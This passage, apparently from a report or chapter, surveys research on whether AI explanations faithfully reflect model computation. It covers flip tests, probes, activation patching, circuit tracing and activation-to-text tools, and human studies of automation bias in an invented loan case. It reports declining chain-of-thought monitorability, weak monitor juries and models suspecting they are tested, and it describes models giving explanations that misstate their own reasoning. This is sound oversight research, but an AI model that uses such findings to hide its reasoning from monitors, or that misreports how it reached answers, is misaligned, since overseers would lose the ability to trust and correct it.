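If a trial accepts only stage IV cancer and a patient is ineligible solely because their cancer is stage III, the stage is the pivotal condition. The solver counts every change equally, so it may also pick a fact that nobody can change, such as the patient's age.

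VERDICT's developers call a system self-faithful if changing the conditions it names as pivotal always changes its decision. The same test would suit a person who says what would have changed their mind. They measure it with the pivotal flip rate:

*pivotal flip rate = decisions that reverse when the named conditions change ÷ decisions tested*

Once the case is in formal terms, VERDICT's rate is 100% by construction, because the solver picks the pivotal conditions by finding changes that reverse the decision. But clinicians work with written records, so the developers also tested the whole system. For each rejected patient, one language model edited the record to remove the stated obstacles and another checked the edit. VERDICT then read the new record from scratch. The developers did the same with ordinary systems, in which a language model makes the decision itself. A clinician reviewed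 15 to 18 of the edits for each system, and the developers used the results to correct the rates. All the systems below used GPT-4.1:

| System | Flip rate | Corrected rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 84.3% | 80.9% (56–95%) |
| Model that assesses each criterion in turn | 65.0% | 72.7% (65–82%) |
| TrialGPT | 61.1% | 55.3% (41–61%) |
| LLMMatch, asked to list the changes needed | 57.7% | 55.8% (44–67%) |
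| LLMMatch | 48.9% | 51.4% (40–68%) |
| ZSPM | 26.6% | 24.1% (17–30%) |

The ordinary systems often rejected a patient again even after the obstacles they had listed were gone. Asking LLMMatch directly what would have to change helped only a little.

VERDICT's lead over the best ordinary system is less certain than the uncorrected rates suggest. The clinician accepted only 7 of the 15 VERDICT edits, so its interval is wide, and it overlaps the other system's. VERDICT reversed its decision on four of those seven edits, no better than the other systems did on their valid edits. That comparison is weak evidence because the developers deliberately chose similar numbers of reversed and unreversed decisions for the clinician to review. They also tested only rejections, so it is unknown how often VERDICT would correctly withdraw an approval.

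The gain in self-faithfulness didn't reduce accuracy. On 552 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT agreed with the reference answers 90.2% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the best ordinary system, although the reference answers came from a panel of GPT-5 judges.

### The translation step

The solver's guarantee applies only after language models have translated the trial and the patient's record into formal conditions. In an audit of 348 criteria, a language model rated 94.3% of VERDICT's translations fully correct. VERDICT sometimes dropped a "not", grouped conditions wrongly or left one out. In at least four of the 40 trials, a numerical range was incomplete, as when "aged 18 to 65" became "at least 18". Translation errors changed 10 of 363 decisions in a second set of cases.

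Gaps in the records caused more trouble. VERDICT's answer differed from the reference answer in 59 of those 363 cases. In 31 of those 59, it had read the criteria correctly but filled in missing information differently. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* acknowledges that the policy on missing information is a value judgment. A strict policy would exclude patients with sparse records, who may also have the least access to care.

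The developers also warn that people can trust formal reasoning too much. A solver's output proves only that the decision follows from the conditions, but because it looks like a proof, a reviewer may check the extracted facts less carefully than they would check ordinary prose.

A lender with a written lending policy could build a similar system. But in the invented loan case, a model trained on past loans produces the score, and it has no written rules for a solver to apply. The lender would have to replace that model, as Rudin would recommend, not just explain it.

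Even then, the postcode could affect the decision by influencing how a language model read an ambiguous entry, such as whether it counted a late payment as missed. The screen would show the missed payment as the pivotal condition, and removing it would reverse the refusal, so the system would pass the flip test. To detect the postcode's influence, the lender would have to change the postcode in the file and check whether the language model still recorded a missed payment.

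## Can an explanation be checked against activity inside the network?

Li and colleagues distinguish four tiers of access. The explanation on a loan officer's screen is the last tier and the furthest from the computation. The table shows what each tier might contain in an invented version of the loan case where a language model writes the recommendation.

| Tier | What the observer has | Invented example |
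|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | Activations and their effects on one another | Activity that represents the applicant's neighbourhood and pushes towards refusal |
| Raw reasoning | The text the model writes before answering | "Debts are high. The missed payment might be a bank error. Long employment record. On balance, refuse." |
| Processed reasoning | A provider's summary or filtered version | "High debts and a missed payment outweigh a long employment record." |
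| User-facing explanation | The text in an interface or report | "Main factors: debt ratio, missed payment." |

The raw reasoning omits the neighbourhood, the summary drops the doubt about the missed payment, and the screen drops the employment record. An officer could recover the doubt and the employment record by asking for the raw reasoning. To find the neighbourhood's influence, someone would have to change the input and rerun the model, or look at the activations.

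### Less of the reasoning is in the text

The raw reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of what models do. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* quotes OpenAI's September 2026 system card, or safety report, for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with its earlier models, and said the set of tasks Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though it still found the chain of thought legible and informative.

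*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the same trend in pre-release tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected.

One of the institute's measures is how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out its working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

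A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out when given the chance. But the argument that a model must write down what it relies on now applies to fewer tasks.

### Reading information from activations

A probe is a small classifier that tries to read one piece of information from a network's activations. Researchers build one in four steps:

1. Collect cases in which they know whether the property of interest is present.
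2. Run the network on each case and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, to predict the property from the activations.
4. Test it on cases it hasn't seen.

The classifier's weights identify a pattern in the activations. Researchers call this pattern a direction and can measure how strongly it is present in any new case.

In a computer security study, Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-14B, an open model, whether each of 200 pieces of code had a flaw that an attacker could exploit. They then fed the model's written analysis back into it and trained probes to detect whether the analysis contained certain steps, such as identifying a flaw or tracing how data moved through the code. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

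The probes' success is weak evidence that the written steps reflect the network's computation, because a classifier that saw only the words of the analysis did about as well. The network had just read those words, so its activations were bound to hold information about them. The probes' advantage over the word-based classifier was also no greater for the model's own analyses than for those written by a different model.

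A probe on a loan model would have the same weakness. It could probably find the postcode in the activations of any network that takes the postcode as an input, even one whose later layers don't use it.

### Changing the activations

To learn whether a network uses the information that a probe detects, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. Li and colleagues replaced the part of the activations along the "identifies a flaw" direction with its average value and ran the model again on 59 cases. This changed the verdict in 15 cases and removed the claim of a flaw from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained one. When they did the same with five random directions, each changed between 5 and 11 verdicts.

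This is modest causal evidence. Disturbing the network at random changed as many as 11 verdicts, so general disruption may account for much of the effect. The difference between the intervention and random disturbance narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only 36 of the 59 cases produced a readable verdict both before and after the change, so the intervention's effect on the verdict in the other 23 is unknown.

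Activation patching is a more targeted method. It uses the same swap as the interchange interventions in causal abstraction, but researchers often use it to find the places an influence passes through rather than to test a particular algorithm. They change one factor in the input and save the activations from that run. Then they run the original input again, replace the activations at one site, such as one layer at one word, with the saved ones, and measure how far the output moves towards the output for the changed input. They repeat this for other sites.

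In the invented loan case, the score is 0.80 with the postcode and 0.45 without it. Suppose that the model is a neural network, and that patching one site from the run without the postcode brings the score down to 0.59, also an invented figure. The share of the postcode's effect that passes through that site is:

*(0.80 − 0.59) ÷ (0.80 − 0.45) = 0.21 ÷ 0.35 = 0.60*

Shares for different sites needn't add up to 1, because the same influence can pass through several sites in turn.

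If the postcode has its own field on the form, changing that field is simpler than patching and tells the officer more. Patching is more useful when a language model infers the neighbourhood from other details, such as an employer's address or the name of a bank branch. Then there is no single field to change, and removing all the clues would also remove legitimate information.

Patching can also find nothing. In a second study, Li and colleagues put 398 questions to DeepSeek-14B, with and without a hint that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without the hint but gave the suggested wrong answer with it. For example, it correctly said that a speech by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem concerned pilgrimage, but switched to trade routes when told that a "Stanford professor" endorsed that answer.

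The researchers then ran seven tests in which they patched activations from the run without the hint into the run with it. In a scan of many sites, some looked promising, but patching them did no more to restore the right answer in cases where the hint had worked than in similar cases where it hadn't. The model's deference to experts may be spread widely through the network, or the methods may be too limited to find where it arises.

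### What the two studies license

Li and colleagues also tested in each study whether other language models could monitor DeepSeek-14B. They propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should publish a licensing statement with it. The statement lists the links the claim depends on, such as those from the computation to the text and from the text to the monitor's verdict. It records whether evidence supports each link, fails to support it, or is missing because nobody tested it. If evidence fails to support a link, the conclusion is not licensed. If every link is either supported or assumed, the conclusion is licensed on condition that the assumptions hold.

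In the security study, the monitor was a jury of three OpenAI models. It was given the code, the written analysis, the final answer and a reference answer, and it graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Its accuracy was 0.42, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 0.53. Across DeepSeek-14B and two other models, the jury graded only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A second human expert with the same materials agreed with the original human grades much more closely than the jury did.

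The jury would probably score higher than 0.42 in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included a high proportion of cases that the monitor had got wrong. A jury drawn from three companies also did better at the easier task of separating correct analyses from the rest, getting 71% right against a baseline of 53%.

These results support the conclusion that this jury can't reliably grade such analyses. They don't show that unfaithful text caused the failure, because comparing an analysis with a reference answer doesn't require the text to reflect the model's computation. Similarly, the intervention on the activations shows that the direction has some influence on the answer, but not that the written analysis as a whole is faithful.

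The monitor in the expert-hint study got all 22 of its cases right, but a rule that looked only at the final answer would have done the same. Every answer that the hint had changed was the wrong one it suggested, and every other answer was correct. The monitor also had the answer key. Nobody has an answer key for a new loan application, so a lender couldn't expect a monitor to do as well.

This evidence underlies the tutoring example, in which Li and colleagues allow flagging swayed answers but not presenting the reasoning as an account of how the model reached them. The reasoning mentioned the expert 73% of the time, but no test connected those mentions to how the hint acted inside the network. Treating the answer as based on the written reasoning is justified only provisionally, until someone edits the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes.

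### Tracing a path through the network

Probes and patches usually test one piece of information or one site at a time. Circuit tracing is an attempt to map the whole path from input to output. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2025, and the interpretability company Goodfire set out to reproduce it on a mechanism that researchers already understood, in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. It has five main steps:

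1. Train a more readable substitute for parts of the network. It consists of features, units that each respond to something recognisable, such as numbers ending in 6.
2. Run a prompt and note which features are active.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the output, and draw the result as a graph.
4. Remove the weak connections and group similar features.
5. Suppress or strengthen some of the features in the original network, and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

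Anthropic used this method to find the two paths by which Claude added 36 and 59. One took "about 36" and "about 60" and produced a sum of roughly 92. The other took "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" and produced "ends in 5". Together, these results gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

Claude had said that it carried the one. Carrying means working out the last digit first and then adding 1 to the tens, but the graph showed a rough total forming separately from the last digit. The researchers could catch the mismatch because Claude had described definite steps. If it had said only that it considered both numbers carefully, they would have had nothing to look for. Many explanations of loan decisions are closer to that kind of vague statement.

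The substitute imitates the network, much as LIME's formula imitates a loan model, so the graph could be wrong about the original. The fifth step guards against this. Anthropic also acknowledged that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. A loan file may contain thousands of words, and Anthropic acknowledged that a person needs hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen.

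Circuit tracing is better at refuting an explanation than at confirming one. One well-tested path that conflicts with the explanation is enough to show the explanation is wrong. To show it is complete, researchers would have to rule out other influences in the part of the computation that the graph leaves out.

### Putting activations into words

Some newer tools produce sentences, which people can read without studying a graph. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. In principle, an auditor could ask what a loan model had inferred about the applicant. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that these tools learn from examples where researchers already know what the activations contain, and may not work well on anything else.

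Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders to avoid the need for such examples. Anthropic explains the basic problem: nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can directly check a description of it. The solution is to score a description by how well another model can rebuild the activation from it. The tool consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

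1. A verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them.

The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

*variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of always guessing the average activation)*

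A score of 0 means the description was no better than guessing the average, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The scores began at 0.3 to 0.4, after preliminary training on summaries of text, and finished at 0.6 to 0.8.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove the description is true. The score doesn't require the description to be readable or to mean what it seems to mean, so the two models could in theory develop a private code. The researchers discourage this by starting with ordinary summaries and penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from them. They also check the descriptions in other ways.

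One check is to edit a tool's description of a model's activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the tool's description suggested that it was planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. Claude then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd.

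Another check is to look for independent evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Following this lead, the researchers found faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

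One of Anthropic's main uses for the tool is to detect whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested. No independent record of such suspicions exists, so the researchers checked whether the tool's results varied as they expected. The tool indicated suspicion more often in tests than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

The tool's main weakness is that its descriptions can include fabricated details. When a text mentioned a historical dynasty, a description might wrongly say that the text named a particular king. The general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Such descriptions may be good enough for an investigator looking for leads, but they are a poor basis for a refusal letter, where it matters whether the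 applicant missed a payment or only asked for more time.

Even an accurate description shows only what the network represents, which may differ from what it uses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, studied this difference in five open models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a short list of active concepts, to compare the concepts active when a model answered directly with those active when it wrote out its reasoning first. The two lists overlapped a good deal. Removing the shared concepts made the answer much less likely, while removing other concepts at random had almost no effect.

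But the amount of overlap was a poor guide to how much the shared concepts mattered. A case with above-average overlap was only 8% more likely than usual to show an above-average effect. Some concepts that mattered never appeared in the written reasoning. An auditor who found that the activations and the explanation shared themes would still need to run a causal test.

### Internal checks in practice

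Anthropic now bases some of its monitors for models in use on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey reports that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The interpretability team also uses its methods after an incident to investigate what a model was "thinking" as it acted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier, away from fully reverse-engineering networks. Neither company is likely to give lenders a complete account of a model's computation to compare with its explanations.

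Automatic detectors of unfaithful reasoning are improving but still make many mistakes. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, built one with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words an activation will make the model more likely to write later. They tracked how these words changed from layer to layer as two open models reasoned, and trained a classifier on reasoning already labelled "faithful" or "unfaithful". Its balanced accuracy averaged about 0.74, compared with about 0.65 for the strongest alternative for each model and 0.5 for guessing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since described a version of the lens that more reliably picks up the intermediate results a model uses, which may make detection more accurate.

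A detector that is wrong about a quarter of the time could help a lender choose which files to examine first, if the lender had tested it on similar files, but it can't certify the explanation on an officer's screen. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) shows why that test matters. The researchers studied small models that reason in activations instead of text, after training them to rely on hints. Probes on the activations behind the final answer were the most consistent way to detect that a hint had changed the answer, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. On a new set of questions, detection held up well for maths but got worse for questions about everyday situations, which are more like a loan file.

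As with the unlearning test, a lender that rents its model usually can't use these methods. A lender running an open model could use the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released for several such models. They found that the descriptions revealed traits of a user that the model could infer from context, such as gender or occupation, so the tool might also reveal that a model had inferred an applicant's neighbourhood. The lender's staff could then patch in activations from a similar application from another neighbourhood and see whether the recommendation changed. If it did, they would know that an explanation listing only the debt ratio and the missed payment was incomplete. If they found no sign of the neighbourhood in the descriptions, the tool might have missed it.

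## Do explanations help people catch a model's errors?

An explanation could pass every test of fidelity and still not help the person who reads it. Researchers measure three outcomes: whether people understand the model well enough to predict its outputs, whether they follow it when it is right, and whether they reject it when it is wrong. Oversight depends mainly on the third, but many experiments report only overall accuracy, which can hide a failure to reject wrong outputs.

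Suppose a loan model is right on 80 of 100 applications, and an officer accepts 80% of its recommendations whether or not they are right. The officer accepts 64 of the 80 good recommendations and rejects 4 of the 20 bad ones, which makes 68 correct decisions. A new explanation then raises acceptance to 90% for good and bad recommendations alike. The officer now accepts 72 good recommendations and rejects 2 bad ones, which makes 74 correct decisions. Accuracy has improved, but the officer catches half as many of the model's errors as before.

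Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment with 290 people, separately measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones and how readily they say yes. In the invented example, only the second measure has changed.

### Following the model's reasoning

Explanations can help people predict what a model will do. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), people guessed how an AI would classify images. Explanations improved their guesses when the AI was wrong but made them slightly worse when it was right. The quality of the explanation mattered a lot, and for 33 of the 89 images, the explanation made guesses worse.

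A chain of thought looks easier to follow than a highlighted image, because it is in ordinary language. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in such a text influenced later ones. They first had to find the real influences:

1. They had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, write out their reasoning on 15 school arithmetic problems.
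2. They chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence and kept all the others.
3. The model wrote the target sentence again, with random variation switched off.
4. Another language model rated how similar the two versions were, from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or less meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and 8 or more meant that it hadn't.

They then gave 50 questions to 80 people, all with university degrees. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced it. As a hint, participants saw how the target would have begun without the influential one. Participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither a scientific background nor spending longer on a question helped. On half the questions, at least 50% of people agreed on an answer, but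 the popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that line, the model planned what to do next instead of restating the distance. A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres.

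In this example, deleting the line changed what the model wrote next, but the model would probably have reached the same total anyway. Levy and colleagues didn't measure effects on the final answer, and the problems were so easy that both models solved all of them. Like Basu and Chakraborty's deletion test, this one can also miss a sentence's influence when the same information appears elsewhere. People also scored very differently on the two models, getting 38% right for DeepSeek-R1 and 21%, worse than guessing, for Qwen-3.

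The 29% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an officer would misread the case for refusing a loan. It is better evidence that people can't tell which sentence led to which just by reading. It also fits the weak correlation Tutek and colleagues found between people's ratings of reasoning steps and the steps' effects on the answer. But a reader who misjudges how the sentences are connected could still notice that a sum is wrong.

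### Finding a mistake in the text

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether people notice mistakes. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, and present each solution in six formats. They kept only problems where all six versions were correct, then planted one error in some of them. Fifty people recruited at a university looked for the errors and said which format they preferred overall.

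| Format | Preferred it | Located the planted error | Saw an error in a correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Answer first, with little reasoning | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| The most common of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |

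Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats but check plain reasoning better. The preference is slight, at 13 of 50 people (26%) versus 11 (22%). Each person checked each format only once, so the false-alarm rates depend on few answers. The gap in locating errors between plain reasoning and the plan format is much larger. A lender that asked its officers which layout they liked could easily choose the worse one.

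These results show that people can find an error in the text, but not that they can find a factor the text leaves out, such as the postcode in the invented loan case.

### Accepting wrong answers

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in earlier experiments that seemed to show explanations improved decisions, the AI was usually far more accurate than the people. An explanation that merely persuaded people to agree with the AI would therefore have raised their scores, though the AI would have scored even higher on its own.

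They designed an experiment in which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so people would gain little accuracy by always agreeing with it. Across three tasks, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

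The AI's help improved decisions. On the beer reviews, people who saw its recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone. People who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it was correct, so the gains when it was right roughly cancelled the losses when it was wrong. Explanations written by an expert did no better.

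Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less with its doubtful recommendations, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. Suspecting that an answer is wrong isn't enough to improve accuracy, because the person still has to find the right one.

Explanations from newer language models can have the same effect. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that reasoning texts and explanations written afterwards each made people who could not check the answers themselves more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

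### When the type of task changes the result

In the first of three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 university students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer at each stage. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer, but the explanation raised it without improving their accuracy.

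In the other two experiments, each student received one kind of support. The AI was right on six of ten questions. The researchers recorded how often students followed it when it was right and how often they recovered from its errors by rejecting a wrong answer and choosing the correct one.

| Task and support | Followed the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
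| Visual puzzles, probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT, probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| LSAT, AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

On the puzzles, students who saw only probabilities recovered from more than twice as many errors as those who read fluent explanations. This is tentative evidence against explanations, because the differences in recovery across the four kinds of support just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .055). Each group had only 20 students, who each faced four errors. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, so the mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

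By contrast, explanations helped students on the LSAT, and the differences there were significant. Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations followed its right answers more often and corrected more of its wrong ones. They scored 72.5% overall, compared with 60% for the AI alone, but still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem, since the reader can compare each step with the question. On a visual puzzle, the reader first has to translate the words into shapes. The probabilities were also less useful on the LSAT, because the AI often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. The two experiments differed in too many ways to isolate a cause.

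### The average across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments. They expressed each result as a standardised difference, roughly the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference.

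The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the people were worse. In one set of experiments, people scored 81% at classifying birds and the AI 73%, and together they scored 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, and together they scored 69%. The researchers suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, oversight becomes less reliable as models become more skilled than the people checking them.

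Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to do the same for generative AI across 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35.

This time, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. This is weak evidence for a lender, because the analysis was exploratory and the experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without. The comparison with people working alone also can't show whether they gained by judging the AI's advice better or by following it more often.

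### Making an answer cheaper to check

To account for these mixed results, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

Their main example is a maze. An AI reports that a route to the exit exists, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws its route, the person can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This works even if the AI is often wrong, because a bad route is easy to recognise. But a bad route doesn't prove that no good one exists, so tracing the line can confirm the AI's claim but can't disprove it.

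An explanation that helps people check an answer to one question can stop helping when the question changes. If the AI claims to have found the nearest of three exits and draws only the route to that one, the person can't tell whether another exit is closer. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest routes to all three.

Fok and Weld support their account with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, including one on lending, the combination did not beat both. In the remaining three it did, but it also did when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which makes it easier to find a rule that fits.

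Later evidence is broadly consistent with this. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checking legal claims were about 5 percentage points more accurate and 24% to 34% faster with an AI assistant that supplied citations than without it. The LSAT result is also consistent, if the students could check the AI's argument against the question.

Loan decisions are much harder to verify. An officer can check a missed payment against the bank's records and recalculate a debt ratio, so links to those records would make data errors easier to catch. But no explanation can show whether an applicant will repay over the next five years. Two applicants with identical files may receive the same recommendation, and one may default while the other repays.

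For this reason, Fok and Weld object to judging people by whether they happened to reject the wrong answers, and prefer to ask whether relying on the AI was the better choice given what the person knew. That is a fairer way to judge an officer, but a lender still needs to count missed errors to tell whether its review process works.

### Does fidelity itself make a difference?

Fok and Weld call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" for a single decision, which seems to undermine the case for fidelity. Even if the AI had found its route through the maze by a different process, the drawn line would still prove that a route exists.

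That is right for the maze, because the person only wants to know about the maze. The loan officer also wants to know whether the refusal depended on the postcode. For questions like that, an explanation is evidence only if it is faithful or someone can rerun the model to test it.

Very few experiments have varied the fidelity of explanations to see how people respond, and even fewer have also kept the explanations equally fluent. Bansal and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues instead compared explanations with other kinds of support. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varied whether the reasoning was correct and how confident it sounded, but not whether it reflected the model's computation.

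Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, did vary fidelity. People classified 15 tweets as offensive or not, then did so again with help from an AI that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some people saw four highlighted words that had driven the AI's decision, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlights. To check that the highlights differed in fidelity, the researchers ran each classifier on the highlighted words alone. The classifiers gave their original answer at least 97% of the time with the faithful highlights, but only 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones.

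Faithful highlights didn't protect people from the most accurate classifier's mistakes. When people had been right and the classifier was wrong, they switched to its answer 36% of the time with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. These figures are rough because each person saw only about one such mistake. With the classifier that was 76% accurate, the rates were all between 11% and 13%, but random highlights lowered people's stated trust.

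Random words also look implausible as explanations, so the experiment changed plausibility along with fidelity. Papenmeier and colleagues recognised this and called for a test of explanations that look sensible but are unfaithful. Such a test could swap explanations between two models that gave the same answer, as Mayne and colleagues did with automated predictors. If people caught more errors with a model's own explanations than with equally fluent ones from the other model, fidelity would be the likely reason.

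Readers can't see whether an explanation is faithful, so fidelity can help them catch errors only if a faithful explanation looks different when the model is wrong. If the model refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode, a faithful explanation would alert a loan officer who knew that the postcode shouldn't count. But a faithful explanation that includes a high debt ratio would look the same whether or not the refusal was right.

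### Evidence for and against each option

Some researchers would rather stop giving people a single recommendation. Miller proposed Evaluative AI, which presents competing hypotheses with the evidence for and against each. The person has to weigh them, so there is no default answer to accept without scrutiny. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) develops the approach further.

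Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. They scored each detail of a house by its weight of evidence:

*weight of evidence = log(chance of the detail if the option is true ÷ chance of the detail if it is false)*

A positive weight supports the option and a negative one counts against it. For example, suppose 30% of borrowers who default have missed a payment before, compared with 10% of those who repay. A missed payment then has a weight of log 3 in favour of default.

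One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second saw that evidence but not the recommendation, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices with no recommendation. The AI was wrong on 6 of the 12 houses.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence only, for the hidden recommendation | 54.2% | 41.3% |
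| Evidence for every price | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Showing people evidence for every price reduced their agreement with wrong answers by about 21 percentage points, but increased their disagreement with right ones by about 7 points. They took no longer. Showing the evidence is worthwhile when the AI is wrong half the time, because it prevents more mistakes than it causes. If the same rates held for a better model, it would cause more mistakes than it prevented once the model was wrong in fewer than about a quarter of cases. A lender might still choose to show the evidence if the mistakes it prevented were more harmful than those it caused.

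The evidence can also mislead people. For one house whose true price was high, the evidence favoured a medium price, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three options chose medium. In the loan case, a two-sided display would probably show the long employment record that the officer's screen leaves out, but it would show the postcode only if the designers included it among the details to score.

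### What long use does to the overseer

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour or less, while a loan officer may review recommendations for years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI gradually erodes the skills people need for it. They focus mainly on AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and ask people to approve actions. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

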